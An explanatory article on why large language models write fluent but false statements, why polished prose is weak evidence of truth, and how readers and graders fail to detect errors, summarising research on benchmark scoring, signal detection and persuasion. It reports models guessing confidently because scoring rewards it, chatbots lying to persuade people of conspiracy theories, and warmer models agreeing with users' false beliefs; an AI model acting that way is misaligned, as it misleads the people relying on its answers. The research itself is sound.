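# Fluent but wrong text from large language models: why quality of writing does not reveal it, and what training to detect it would need to cover

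## What fluent but wrong text is, and how the ability to detect it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers are nearly always grammatical, well organised and confident in tone, and many of them are correct. When an answer is wrong, though, the writing is usually just as good. Here is an invented reply to a question about the Suez Canal:

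> The Suez Canal opened in November 1869, after ten years of work under the French diplomat Ferdinand de Lesseps. It runs from Port Said on the Mediterranean to Suez on the Red Sea, and because the two seas stand at almost the same level, it has no locks. Britain had opposed the project, but changed course in 1882, when it bought the Egyptian ruler's shares and became the company's largest single shareholder.

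The date of the purchase is wrong, because Britain bought the shares in 1875. British troops occupied Egypt in 1882, so the false date sounds about right to someone who half remembers the period. Changing it to 1875 would not alter the sentence's grammar, length or tone, so a reader who does not already know the date cannot detect the error from the wording. Checking some other detail could mislead the reader, because the opening date and the lack of locks are correct and would make the whole passage look reliable.

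Fluency is how smooth, well organised and easy to read a text is, regardless of whether it is true. Surface quality is everything a reader can judge without checking the content, including fluency, length, tone, formatting and the presence of citations. A claim is one statement in a text that can be true or false on its own. The Suez passage contains about a dozen claims, and the false one does not affect its surface quality.

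### How a model comes to write false statements

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the more probable, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. An answer of a few hundred words takes a few hundred rounds. The basic procedure has no step that checks whether a sentence is true, though some developers connect their models to a search engine, and some models write out pages of working before the answer.

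The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it gives the passages in that text a higher probability. This lowers the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a passage x from the training text. The formula has no term for truth, so true statements get a high probability only insofar as the training text is true and the truth either follows a pattern or comes up often enough for the model to store it.

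Cleaner training text would not entirely fix the problem. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued that a model which predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave a more general version of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, starting from training text that contains no errors.

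Their argument compares writing statements with a job that looks easier, which is sorting finished statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can serve as a sorter: read off the probability it gives to a statement, and call the statement valid if that number is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues put the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Such a sorter can fail in two ways. If it passes a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood an appreciable probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a truth, the model gives the truth too little probability, and the missing probability has to sit somewhere else, mostly on falsehoods, because there are so many more of them. Either way, a sorting error becomes a writing error. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is:

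error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

The 2 appears because the sorting test contains equal numbers of true and false statements, so its error rate averages the two kinds of failure, whereas the writing error adds them. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold, which is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could lower its average −log p̂(x) by a simple rescaling.

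Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. A name gives no clue to the date, so for someone who never appears in the training text, the sorter can do no better than chance. Its error rate is then a half, and the bound on the writing error is close to 1. The number of facts that appear just once gives an estimate of how many never appear at all, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, then a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should still get Einstein's birthday right, because that date occurs many times. A current model would probably get the Suez date right for the same reason, but get a similar date wrong in the history of a company that few people have written about.

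In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title that was believable but wrong; ChatGPT's was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning".

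The bound applies to models straight out of pretraining and does not make such errors inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else, would never make one. It would also predict text very badly, which is why pretraining does not produce such a program. After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn the text predictor into a useful assistant, and this might be expected to teach models to output "I don't know" when they don't know the answer.

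Kalai and colleagues blame scoring for the fact that language models often guess instead of answering "I don't know". Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. Suppose a model is asked for a date and has a 10% chance of getting it right. A guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. The same scoring favours "30 September" over "some time in autumn", and readers tend to take a precise date as a sign of knowledge.

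As a remedy, they propose adding an instruction to each question to answer only if more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

The arithmetic about guessing is hard to dispute. It is less certain that this scoring is the main reason false answers persist, because that inference depends on how much developers tune their models to those benchmarks. Still, if guessing depends on choices in training, its frequency should vary a lot between developers, and the figures below show that it does.

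### Hallucination, confabulation and the question of authorship

Most researchers call these false statements "hallucinations", but the word fits badly because a person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there. Kalai and colleagues use the term but note that the human experience is fundamentally different. "Confabulation" is closer. Neurologists use it for the false memories that some patients produce to fill a gap, with no intention to deceive. Applied to a language model, it means false or unsupported content that the model states as fact. The definition includes "unsupported" because a birthday picked at random will be right about one time in 365, and a correct guess is still a confabulation. "Hallucination" still appears in the names of tests, often with a narrower meaning.

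Whether a text is true is also a different question from whether a machine wrote it. Plenty of software, and a good deal of folk wisdom about favourite words and punctuation, is meant to identify machine-written text, but knowing who or what wrote a text is very little help in judging whether it is true. The Suez passage is seven years out whoever wrote it, and a chatbot could have written a correct version. Someone could become very good at recognising machine prose and still be very bad at finding the wrong date in it.

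### How often current models are wrong

The error rate depends on the model, the questions and what counts as an error. The most useful recent figures on factual recall come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose benchmark tests what models learned in training about business, law, health, software and other fields. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals to answer.

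In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that rate as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, two newer OpenAI models.

People easily misread a figure like 59% as "most of its answers are false". The firm also publishes accuracy and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, as percentages of all questions). These can be used to calculate the share of the answers a model gives that are wrong, which is the number a reader would want. The figures in the last two columns below, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2 come from that arithmetic. They are approximate and leave out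 partial answers.

| Model, autumn 2026 | Right, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model on the benchmark and the highest hallucination rate in the table. Both are possible because the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 has few of these, but it gives a wrong answer to more than half of them. About one in eight of its answers is wrong, compared with roughly one in 24 for Gemini 4 Argon, which leaves far more questions unanswered. These are demanding specialist questions, and the proportions would differ for everyday ones.

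The rates also change quickly. When the benchmark came out, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, each with 39% accuracy. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% to 51% between two successive OpenAI models, with only a modest rise in accuracy. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so these older numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the table. But such a large drop in the hallucination rate, with so little gain in accuracy, is hard to explain unless training can change how often a model guesses.

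In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested how five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) answered health questions, in an audit published in BMJ Open. Experts rated 49.6% of the responses as problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly so, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026). The team chose cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance because misinformation is common in those areas. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains that they also designed the prompts to push the models towards misinformation. The companies have since replaced those models. The audit is good evidence that chatbots of that date gave way under pressure on contested topics, but it is little guide to how often someone with an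 ordinary question gets a bad answer today.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Individual people, working without tools, got 91% right on the subset they attempted. To measure consistency, the researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants and ran each variant six times. From those runs they calculated how likely a model was to get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four variants four times. For the same five models, that probability averaged 86%.

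Two features of the test lower the scores. Each question is one that at least one model got wrong while the test was being built, and 58% of the questions include an image, with visual mistakes accounting for 73% of all wrong answers. The 86% is therefore not a reliable figure for text alone. The gap between the two scores is more informative, because it shows that even several good answers are weak grounds for trusting the next one on a nearly identical question.

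Kelly and colleagues also found that most wrong answers expressed no doubt. Among the prompts that a model failed, hedging appeared in 39% of cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A language model did the labelling, and a second one found somewhat less hedging but the same order. These figures don't show whether hedging helps readers spot wrong answers, because the researchers did not label the correct answers, where hedging may be just as common.

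### Measuring how well a reader detects errors

The number of errors readers catch does not by itself measure how well they detect errors, because a reader who calls everything wrong catches every error. A test of detection must also include correct items and record how readers judge them.

Suppose a reader checks 200 answers, 100 wrong and 100 right, and flags those that seem wrong. The reader flags 60 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. The hit rate, which is the share of wrong answers flagged, is 60%. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers flagged, is 20%. The reader then sees an on-screen warning that chatbots often make things up, and checks another 200 answers of the same difficulty. This time the reader flags 80 wrong answers and 40 right ones.

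The warning made the reader more suspicious of everything, which the hit rate alone does not show. The hit rate rose from 60% to 80%, but the reader also rejected twice as many good answers, so the total of correct verdicts stayed at 140 out of 200.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from work on radar, gives a way to measure the distinction. Suppose each answer gives the reader an impression of wrongness that can be scored from low to high. Wrong answers score higher on average, but the scores for right and wrong answers form overlapping bell curves of the same width. The reader flags every answer that scores above a cut-off. The distance between the curves and the position of the cut-off then completely describe the reader's performance.

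The distance between the curves is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". Its unit is the standard deviation of the curves, and it comes straight from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. (In spreadsheets, this function is NORM.S.INV.) d′ is 0.253 − (−0.842) before the warning and 0.842 − (−0.253) after it. Both equal 1.095, or about 1.10. A reader who cannot tell wrong answers from right ones at all has a d′ of 0, and one who flags 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones has a d′ of about 2.

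The position of the cut-off is called response bias, which is a checker's general readiness to call things wrong. A common measure is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is positive for a reader who is slow to flag text and negative for one who is quick to flag it. The warning moved c from +0.29 to −0.29 but left d′ unchanged. If the reader had gone from 60 hits and 20 false alarms to 80 hits with false alarms still at 20, d′ would have risen to 1.68, and we could say that detection had improved.

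One reader's results on 200 answers give only a rough estimate of d′, between about 0.7 and 1.5 in this example, so a small change after a lesson could easily be chance. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so testers usually adjust the counts slightly. Scores also depend on whether an item is a whole passage or a single claim. A reader who flags the whole Suez passage for an unrelated reason, such as dislike of de Lesseps, still scores a hit, whereas scoring by claim requires the reader to pick out the year.

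Half of the 200 answers were also wrong, which is rarely true of real answers. The share of items that are wrong, called the base rate, affects how often a flag is correct. In the test, before the warning, 60 of the reader's 80 flags were correct, or 75%. If the same reader checked 1,000 answers of which 50 were wrong, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, they would flag 30 of the wrong answers and 190 of the 950 right ones. Only 14% of the flags would then be correct, although the reader's skill had not changed.

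After the warning, the same pile yields 40 justified flags and 380 false alarms, which means 10 more errors caught and 190 more needless checks. That may be worthwhile for drug doses, but it isn't for restaurant tips. A warning that only shifts response bias can therefore still be useful when a missed error would do serious harm and a check takes little effort.

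## Why good writing is weak evidence of truth

Readers have long treated good writing as a sign of a reliable author. Good writing is evidence of truth only to the extent that it is more common in true texts than in false ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that 800 of 1,000 texts are right and 200 are wrong, so a reader should start out 80% confident in any one of them. Suppose also that 80% of the right texts are polished, but only 20% of the wrong ones are. Then 640 right texts and 40 wrong ones are polished, and a reader who sees polish can raise their confidence to 640/680, or 94%. The unpolished texts include 160 right ones and 160 wrong ones, so clumsy prose should lower the reader's confidence to 50%.

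Now suppose that nearly all the texts are polished, including 99% of the right ones and 98% of the wrong ones. The polished texts then include 792 right ones and 196 wrong ones, so a reader's confidence in a polished text stays at 80%. Lack of polish is also little use as a warning, because only 12 of the 1,000 texts are unpolished, and discarding them all would remove just 4 of the 200 wrong ones.

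Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results in one line:

odds after = odds before × (share of right texts with polish ÷ share of wrong texts with polish)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. A confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. In the first case the ratio is 80/20, or 4, which raises the odds to 16 to 1. In the second it is 99/98, or about 1.01, so the odds barely change. The change depends on this ratio, not on how good the prose is, so a feature found in 99% of true texts is almost useless as evidence if 98% of false texts have it too.

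A reader who moves from the first situation to the second without changing habits will expect about one polished text in 17 to be wrong, when the actual rate is one in five.

This doesn't make polished text suspicious. The text in the second case is still 80% likely to be right, but readers need evidence other than the prose to know that, such as the model's record on similar questions. As models improve, that figure will rise, and readers will have good reason to trust the text more because the models are more accurate, not because the prose is polished.

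### Why polish meant more when people did the writing

The first case roughly fits human authors. The figures of 80% and 20% are guesses, but there are good reasons to think that good writing and accuracy go together in human work. Someone who takes the time to rewrite an awkward paragraph is more likely than most to have checked the facts in it. Knowing a subject also makes it easier to write about clearly, and publishers who pay for a copy editor often pay for some fact-checking too. Teachers relied on the same link. A student who wrote clearly had usually thought clearly, according to the opinion piece *Fluency is not evidence of quality*.

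Good writing was never very closely linked to truth. Advertisers, fraudsters and politicians' speechwriters all write well for purposes that don't depend on the text being true, and plenty of careful scientists write badly. Despite these exceptions, good writing can be a useful cue to truth on average, particularly if the reader knows who is selling something.

Because of how it learns, a language model can write well about a topic and still get the facts wrong. Nearly every passage of its training text gives it practice at grammar, paragraphing and an assured tone, whereas many facts appear only rarely. The quality of its writing therefore varies little between topics, while its accuracy varies a great deal.

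In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new kind of difficulty. Readers who discover this difficulty may feel tricked. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, attributes that impression to training that favours plausible language and to readers' own habits of mind, not to anyone's intention to deceive.

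Good writing is now weaker evidence of a writer's care, even when a text has a named human author who is responsible for every claim. Anyone can paste a careless draft into a chatbot and get back a careful-sounding one with the same mistakes.

### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

People might be able to drop a cue that has stopped working if they knew they were using it, but much of the time they probably don't know. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information "processing fluency", and they have found that it affects judgements of truth even when it comes from something irrelevant.

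In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that stood out clearly from the background and others in colours that were harder to read. The colours had no bearing on whether the statements were true, but people called the clearly visible statements true more often than chance would predict. Their answers were at chance for the statements that were harder to read.

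Wording can have a similar effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) gave people unfamiliar sayings in either a rhyming version ("woes unite foes") or a non-rhyming version with the same meaning ("woes unite enemies"). People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The advantage shrank when the researchers told them to separate a saying's poetry from its meaning, which suggests that people can discount this kind of cue if someone points it out at the right moment.

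The largest body of evidence concerns repetition. A statement is easier to take in the second time, and many experiments since the 1970s have found that people then rate it as more likely to be true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found it even for falsehoods that participants knew enough to reject. For example, reading that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots made the claim seem truer later, even to people who knew the word "kilt".

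Unkelbach (2007) argued that people learn from experience to trust statements that come easily to mind, because in ordinary life such statements are more often true. He tested this by giving people feedback on a set of statements in which the easy ones were mostly false. Afterwards they treated ease as a sign of falsehood. This is encouraging and fits the likelihood argument, since people seemed to be learning the ratio from the examples. But Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found that this learning did not transfer well. People who had learned to distrust statements in clear colours still trusted repeated ones.

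These experiments used single sentences, and most varied the print or the number of exposures rather than the quality of the prose. They make it plausible that a well-organised answer of 400 words gains some unearned credibility, but they don't measure how much. The feedback that reversed the habit in the laboratory is mostly missing outside it, since chatbot readers who believe a wrong answer and never check it don't learn that smooth text has misled them.

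### Missing errors that contradict what one knows

Knowing the right answer gives some protection against a false one, but less than most people would guess. Most people answer "two" to the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", even though they know that Noah built the ark and can say so when asked directly.

Erickson and Mattson (1981) first studied this failure, which psychologists now call the Moses illusion. They warned participants that some questions might contain errors and had them read the questions aloud, so participants had not simply skipped the name. The explanation that best fits later research is that readers check each word only loosely against what they know. Moses, like Noah, is an old man from the Bible with a story about water, so his name can pass that check. More people notice the error when the substituted name has less in common with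 Noah.

In *Expertise Effects in the Moses Illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students of history and biology questions from both fields and told them to watch for errors. One question was in which US state the forty-niners had searched for oil, when they had actually searched for gold. The students, who counted as experts in their own field, missed fewer errors there than in the other field, but they still missed some, even when the wrong word was in bold and underlined.

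A language model's mistakes tend to be of this kind. Training makes the model favour words that are likely in the context, so when it gets a name or a date wrong, the substitute is usually close to the right one. The false date in the Suez example, 1882, is only seven years from the right one and belongs to the history of the same two countries. Even someone who knows the correct date can miss an error like that if they are reading for the general sense.

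Making text harder to read probably wouldn't help readers catch more errors. Song and Schwarz (2008) found that people caught the Moses error more often in a hard-to-read font, but they tested only a few dozen students. Other researchers had reported that such fonts help people avoid mistakes on trick maths questions. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 studies of the maths claim, with more than 7,000 participants, and found no benefit.

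### Experiments with chatbots' answers

The older studies don't show whether any of this matters with real chatbots. Four recent sets of experiments provide evidence on that question, but they varied quite different things, and only the first two varied the wording itself.

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands had people read chats about *The Lord of the Rings*. The wording was fluent or curt and the content was true or false, in all four combinations. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Most participants who had passed a quiz on the subject still missed the errors.

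The tie means that the false chatbot gained as much from its wording as it lost through its errors. Both effects could have been small if most people missed the errors. The quiz result is more worrying. People who had the knowledge to catch the mistakes mostly didn't use it, as the Moses illusion would lead one to expect.

Length is another feature that readers can judge without checking anything. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all since replaced. People overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

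In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers described two gaps. The "calibration gap" is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's confidence, which the researchers took from the probabilities the model computes. The "discrimination gap" is the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. The second gap is closer to sensitivity and matters more for detection. If longer explanations raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike, they shift response bias towards acceptance and leave readers no better at finding errors.

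Calling an answer right or wrong also assumes that the reader is willing to judge it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this willingness in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants could also consult a chatbot that ran on Step 3.5 Flash, a model chosen because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

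In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who had it. In a near-repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% without the chatbot and 3% with it. A later experiment asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The average rating was 29.6 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it, but people got 28% of the questions right without it and 10% with it.

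Marcoccia and colleagues then paid people for accuracy. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing. The results below are from the version that reminded people of this at every question. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 28% | 40% |
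| Chatbot, no payment for accuracy | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No chatbot, payment for accuracy | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Chatbot, payment for accuracy | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Without payment, access to the chatbot raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. In about 30 of those points, people would otherwise have said "I don't know", and in the other 17 they would have been right. With payment, people consulted the chatbot less (4.5 times out of six, down from 5.3) and did a little better. Under the payment rule, the average person with the chatbot would still have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for the average person without it.

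In a final experiment, the chatbot's wrong answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines. When participants earned nothing for accuracy, they answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without the chatbot and 1% of the time with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues seem to go too far in saying that this cannot be sensible reliance on a good tool, on the grounds that the tool was nearly always wrong. The participants had no way of knowing that somebody had picked the questions to make it fail, and chatbots often answer everyday questions about films correctly. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash frequently got most of these same questions right. Replacing "I don't know" with a chatbot's answer can be reasonable even when the answer turns out to be wrong. The jump in confidence is harder to defend, as is the loss of answers that people would have got right by themselves.

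The experiments also varied whether people had access to an answer, not how it was written, so they can't show that fluency caused the effect. A one-word answer such as "green" might have had the same effect. They do show that access to an answer was enough for people to stop treating a question as one they couldn't answer, and readers who have no doubts have no reason to check what they read.

The fourth set of experiments comes closest to the case in which polish is equally common in true and false text, because the same models wrote both. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it, discussed it with a chatbot, and then rated their belief again. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to argue either for or against the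 theory, and in most versions they allowed it to lie.

The chatbots that argued against the theories did not consistently change people's beliefs more than the chatbots that argued for them. They should have if true arguments had a natural advantage. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, for the four newest models in the study.

| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it | False claims when arguing for it |
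|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 down | 23.2 up | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 down | 16.1 up | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 down | 20.9 up | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | down | 14.0 down | 4% |

GPT-5.2 is the exception because it mostly ignored the instruction to argue for the theory and argued against it instead. The other three chatbots moved people by broadly similar amounts in whichever direction they argued. Costello and colleagues suggest that chatbots persuade by supplying many relevant-looking facts, and that people cannot check them during a conversation.

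Accurate arguments still had some advantages. When the researchers told GPT-4o, an older model, to use only accurate information, its arguments against the theories worked as well as before. Its arguments for them became less persuasive, raising belief by less than 5 points, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. Arguments against a theory also produced more of the very large changes of mind, and immediate corrections more than reversed the effect of the false arguments. People who heard a case against a theory became much less willing to post in support of it, while arguments for a theory, though they raised belief, had little effect on what people were willing to post.

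The participants had all picked a theory on which they were undecided, and the study measured how far their views moved. It did not test whether they could identify false statements. Someone could spot three false claims in a conversation and still come away more inclined to believe the conclusion. The study is therefore indirect evidence about detection, but it is good evidence against the idea that people will find false arguments unconvincing even when they are written as well as true ones.

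### Whether hedging, vagueness or precision can still help

Polish is only one aspect of style, and other features of the wording may carry information that a practised reader can learn to use. *Fluency is not evidence of quality* recommends ignoring fluency altogether. That is about right for polish, but it would be a mistake to extend the advice to other features without checking the evidence for each.

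Hedging is the feature of writing with the best claim to be evidence of whether an answer is right. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" should be more common in wrong answers than in right ones, if the model's wording follows its internal probabilities at all. But readers most need to know how far to trust an answer with no hedge, and figures from Kelly and colleagues limit how much the lack of a hedge can raise that trust. They found hedging in only 7% of the prompts that OpenAI's models failed, so 93% of the failures carried no hedge. Even if those models never hedged when they were right, the likelihood ratio for an unhedged answer would be 100/93, or about 1.08, which would raise a reader's confidence that the answer is right from 80% to 81%. For Anthropic's models, which hedged in 39% of failures, the same assumption would raise it from 80% to about 87%. The real gains must be smaller,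 because models do sometimes hedge correct answers. The exact figures would also differ for more ordinary questions.

A model's stated confidence is not enough on its own to show whether its answer is right. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, prompted models of that period to express their confidence in words. On average, 47% of their confident answers were wrong.

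Hedging could become more useful if developers tied it to the probability that a model gives its answer. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote models' explanations to sound sure or unsure according to that probability. Both of the gaps they measured narrowed, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones and less overconfident in general. This is the clearest evidence that style can carry information about truth. It did so here because the researchers matched the wording to the probabilities, and a reader of an ordinary chatbot can't tell from the words whether anyone has done the same.

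Readers also interpret hedging differently. In an experiment with 24 participants that Aalborg University describes, confident wording generally made answers seem more credible, but one participant lost trust at once when the chatbot was too assertive, and another found "I'm not sure" honest. These reactions don't help much in judging accuracy unless assertive and hesitant answers differ in how often they are wrong.

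A vague claim is less likely to be wrong than an exact one because it rules out less. For example, "Britain bought the shares in the nineteenth century" is true, but "Britain bought the shares in 1882" is false. A vague answer from a person does suggest that they don't know the details, but a reader who marks down vague answers for that reason may end up preferring exact claims that are more likely to be wrong.

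Exact figures deserve less trust than they usually get, for the same reason. A person who gives a precise number has generally measured it or looked it up, since most people hesitate to make one up. A model can produce one by generating a few more tokens, whether or not it has a source. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper. Claude said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper, which studied poetry workshops on environmental change in Manchester and Bristol. It did not examine memory or contain the 27% figure. He remarks that such a figure makes a sentence feel checked, and that he would not have caught the error in somebody else's work.

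One anecdote can't establish that oddly precise figures are a sign of error, and they probably aren't a reliable one, since accurate research summaries are full of them too. To know whether a figure like 27% should raise or lower a reader's confidence, someone would have to count how often such figures appear in both correct and false summaries. Until then, an unexpected number is a good place to start checking but isn't enough to judge whether a summary is true.

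Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effect of tone by retraining five models to sound warmer and comparing each with its original. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the warm versions were significantly more likely to make factual errors and to agree with users' false beliefs. Readers may still take a friendly tone as a sign of accuracy, since McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people trust a more conversational chatbot more, even when it is wrong. The experiment does not justify assuming that a friendly answer is probably false, because it compared two versions of each model, while a reader normally sees only one and cannot tell whether making it friendlier made it less accurate.

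## What readers and paid graders miss, and what follows when models are trained on their ratings

Most people in the experiments above read casually and had little chance to check an answer. Graders, who rate model answers for research, to train a model or as part of a job, are in a better position because they usually have written instructions, pay and permission to look things up. Their mistakes also have wider effects than an ordinary reader's, because developers use ratings to compare models and train new ones.

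### Programmers who could run the code

Programming should be one of the easier subjects for human judges to assess, since a wrong answer often fails as soon as someone runs it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They spent about 216 hours comparing each reply with the accepted human answer and with documentation, and found incorrect information in 52% of the replies.

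They then asked 12 programmers, nearly all of them students, to judge pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. The pairs came from eight of the questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or roughly two minutes per answer. They could search the web and run code, but not search Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

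The participants failed to recognise wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time. They preferred the human answer in 65% of pairs, so ChatGPT's polish did not win overall. But when they did prefer ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. Since ChatGPT had got 63% of the eight questions wrong to begin with, the fact that someone preferred its answer was no sign that the answer was right. (There were only about 20 such choices, too few to show that preference pointed the wrong way.)

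Seven of the 12 said afterwards that wrong answers had convinced them by being thorough, insightful and easy to read. Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference, though a study this small could easily miss one. Participants correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, so recognising its style evidently didn't help them find its mistakes.

The 52% figure describes a model that OpenAI replaced long ago. The 39% figure depends on people as well as the model, so it may be less outdated. But Kabir and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so the programmers' sensitivity is unknown.

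### Assertive wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects the errors that graders find. They added a hidden instruction to each request, telling the model to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. The requests were for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice, and the five models included Llama 2 13B. Graders recruited online marked each answer for several kinds of error and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

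The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request. Its last column divides the graders' figure by the researchers' figure. This is the highest hit rate the graders could have had, because it assumes that every error they marked was real.

| Tone requested | Answers with a factual error, according to graders | According to the researchers | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
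| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The graders' ranking is the reverse of the researchers'. A developer who chose a tone by the graders' error counts would have picked the assertive one, which was wrong most often. The researchers' figures are rough, because a sample of 300 split evenly over five versions of the instruction (including two that varied the complexity of the language) leaves only about 60 answers for each. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for the small sample to explain.

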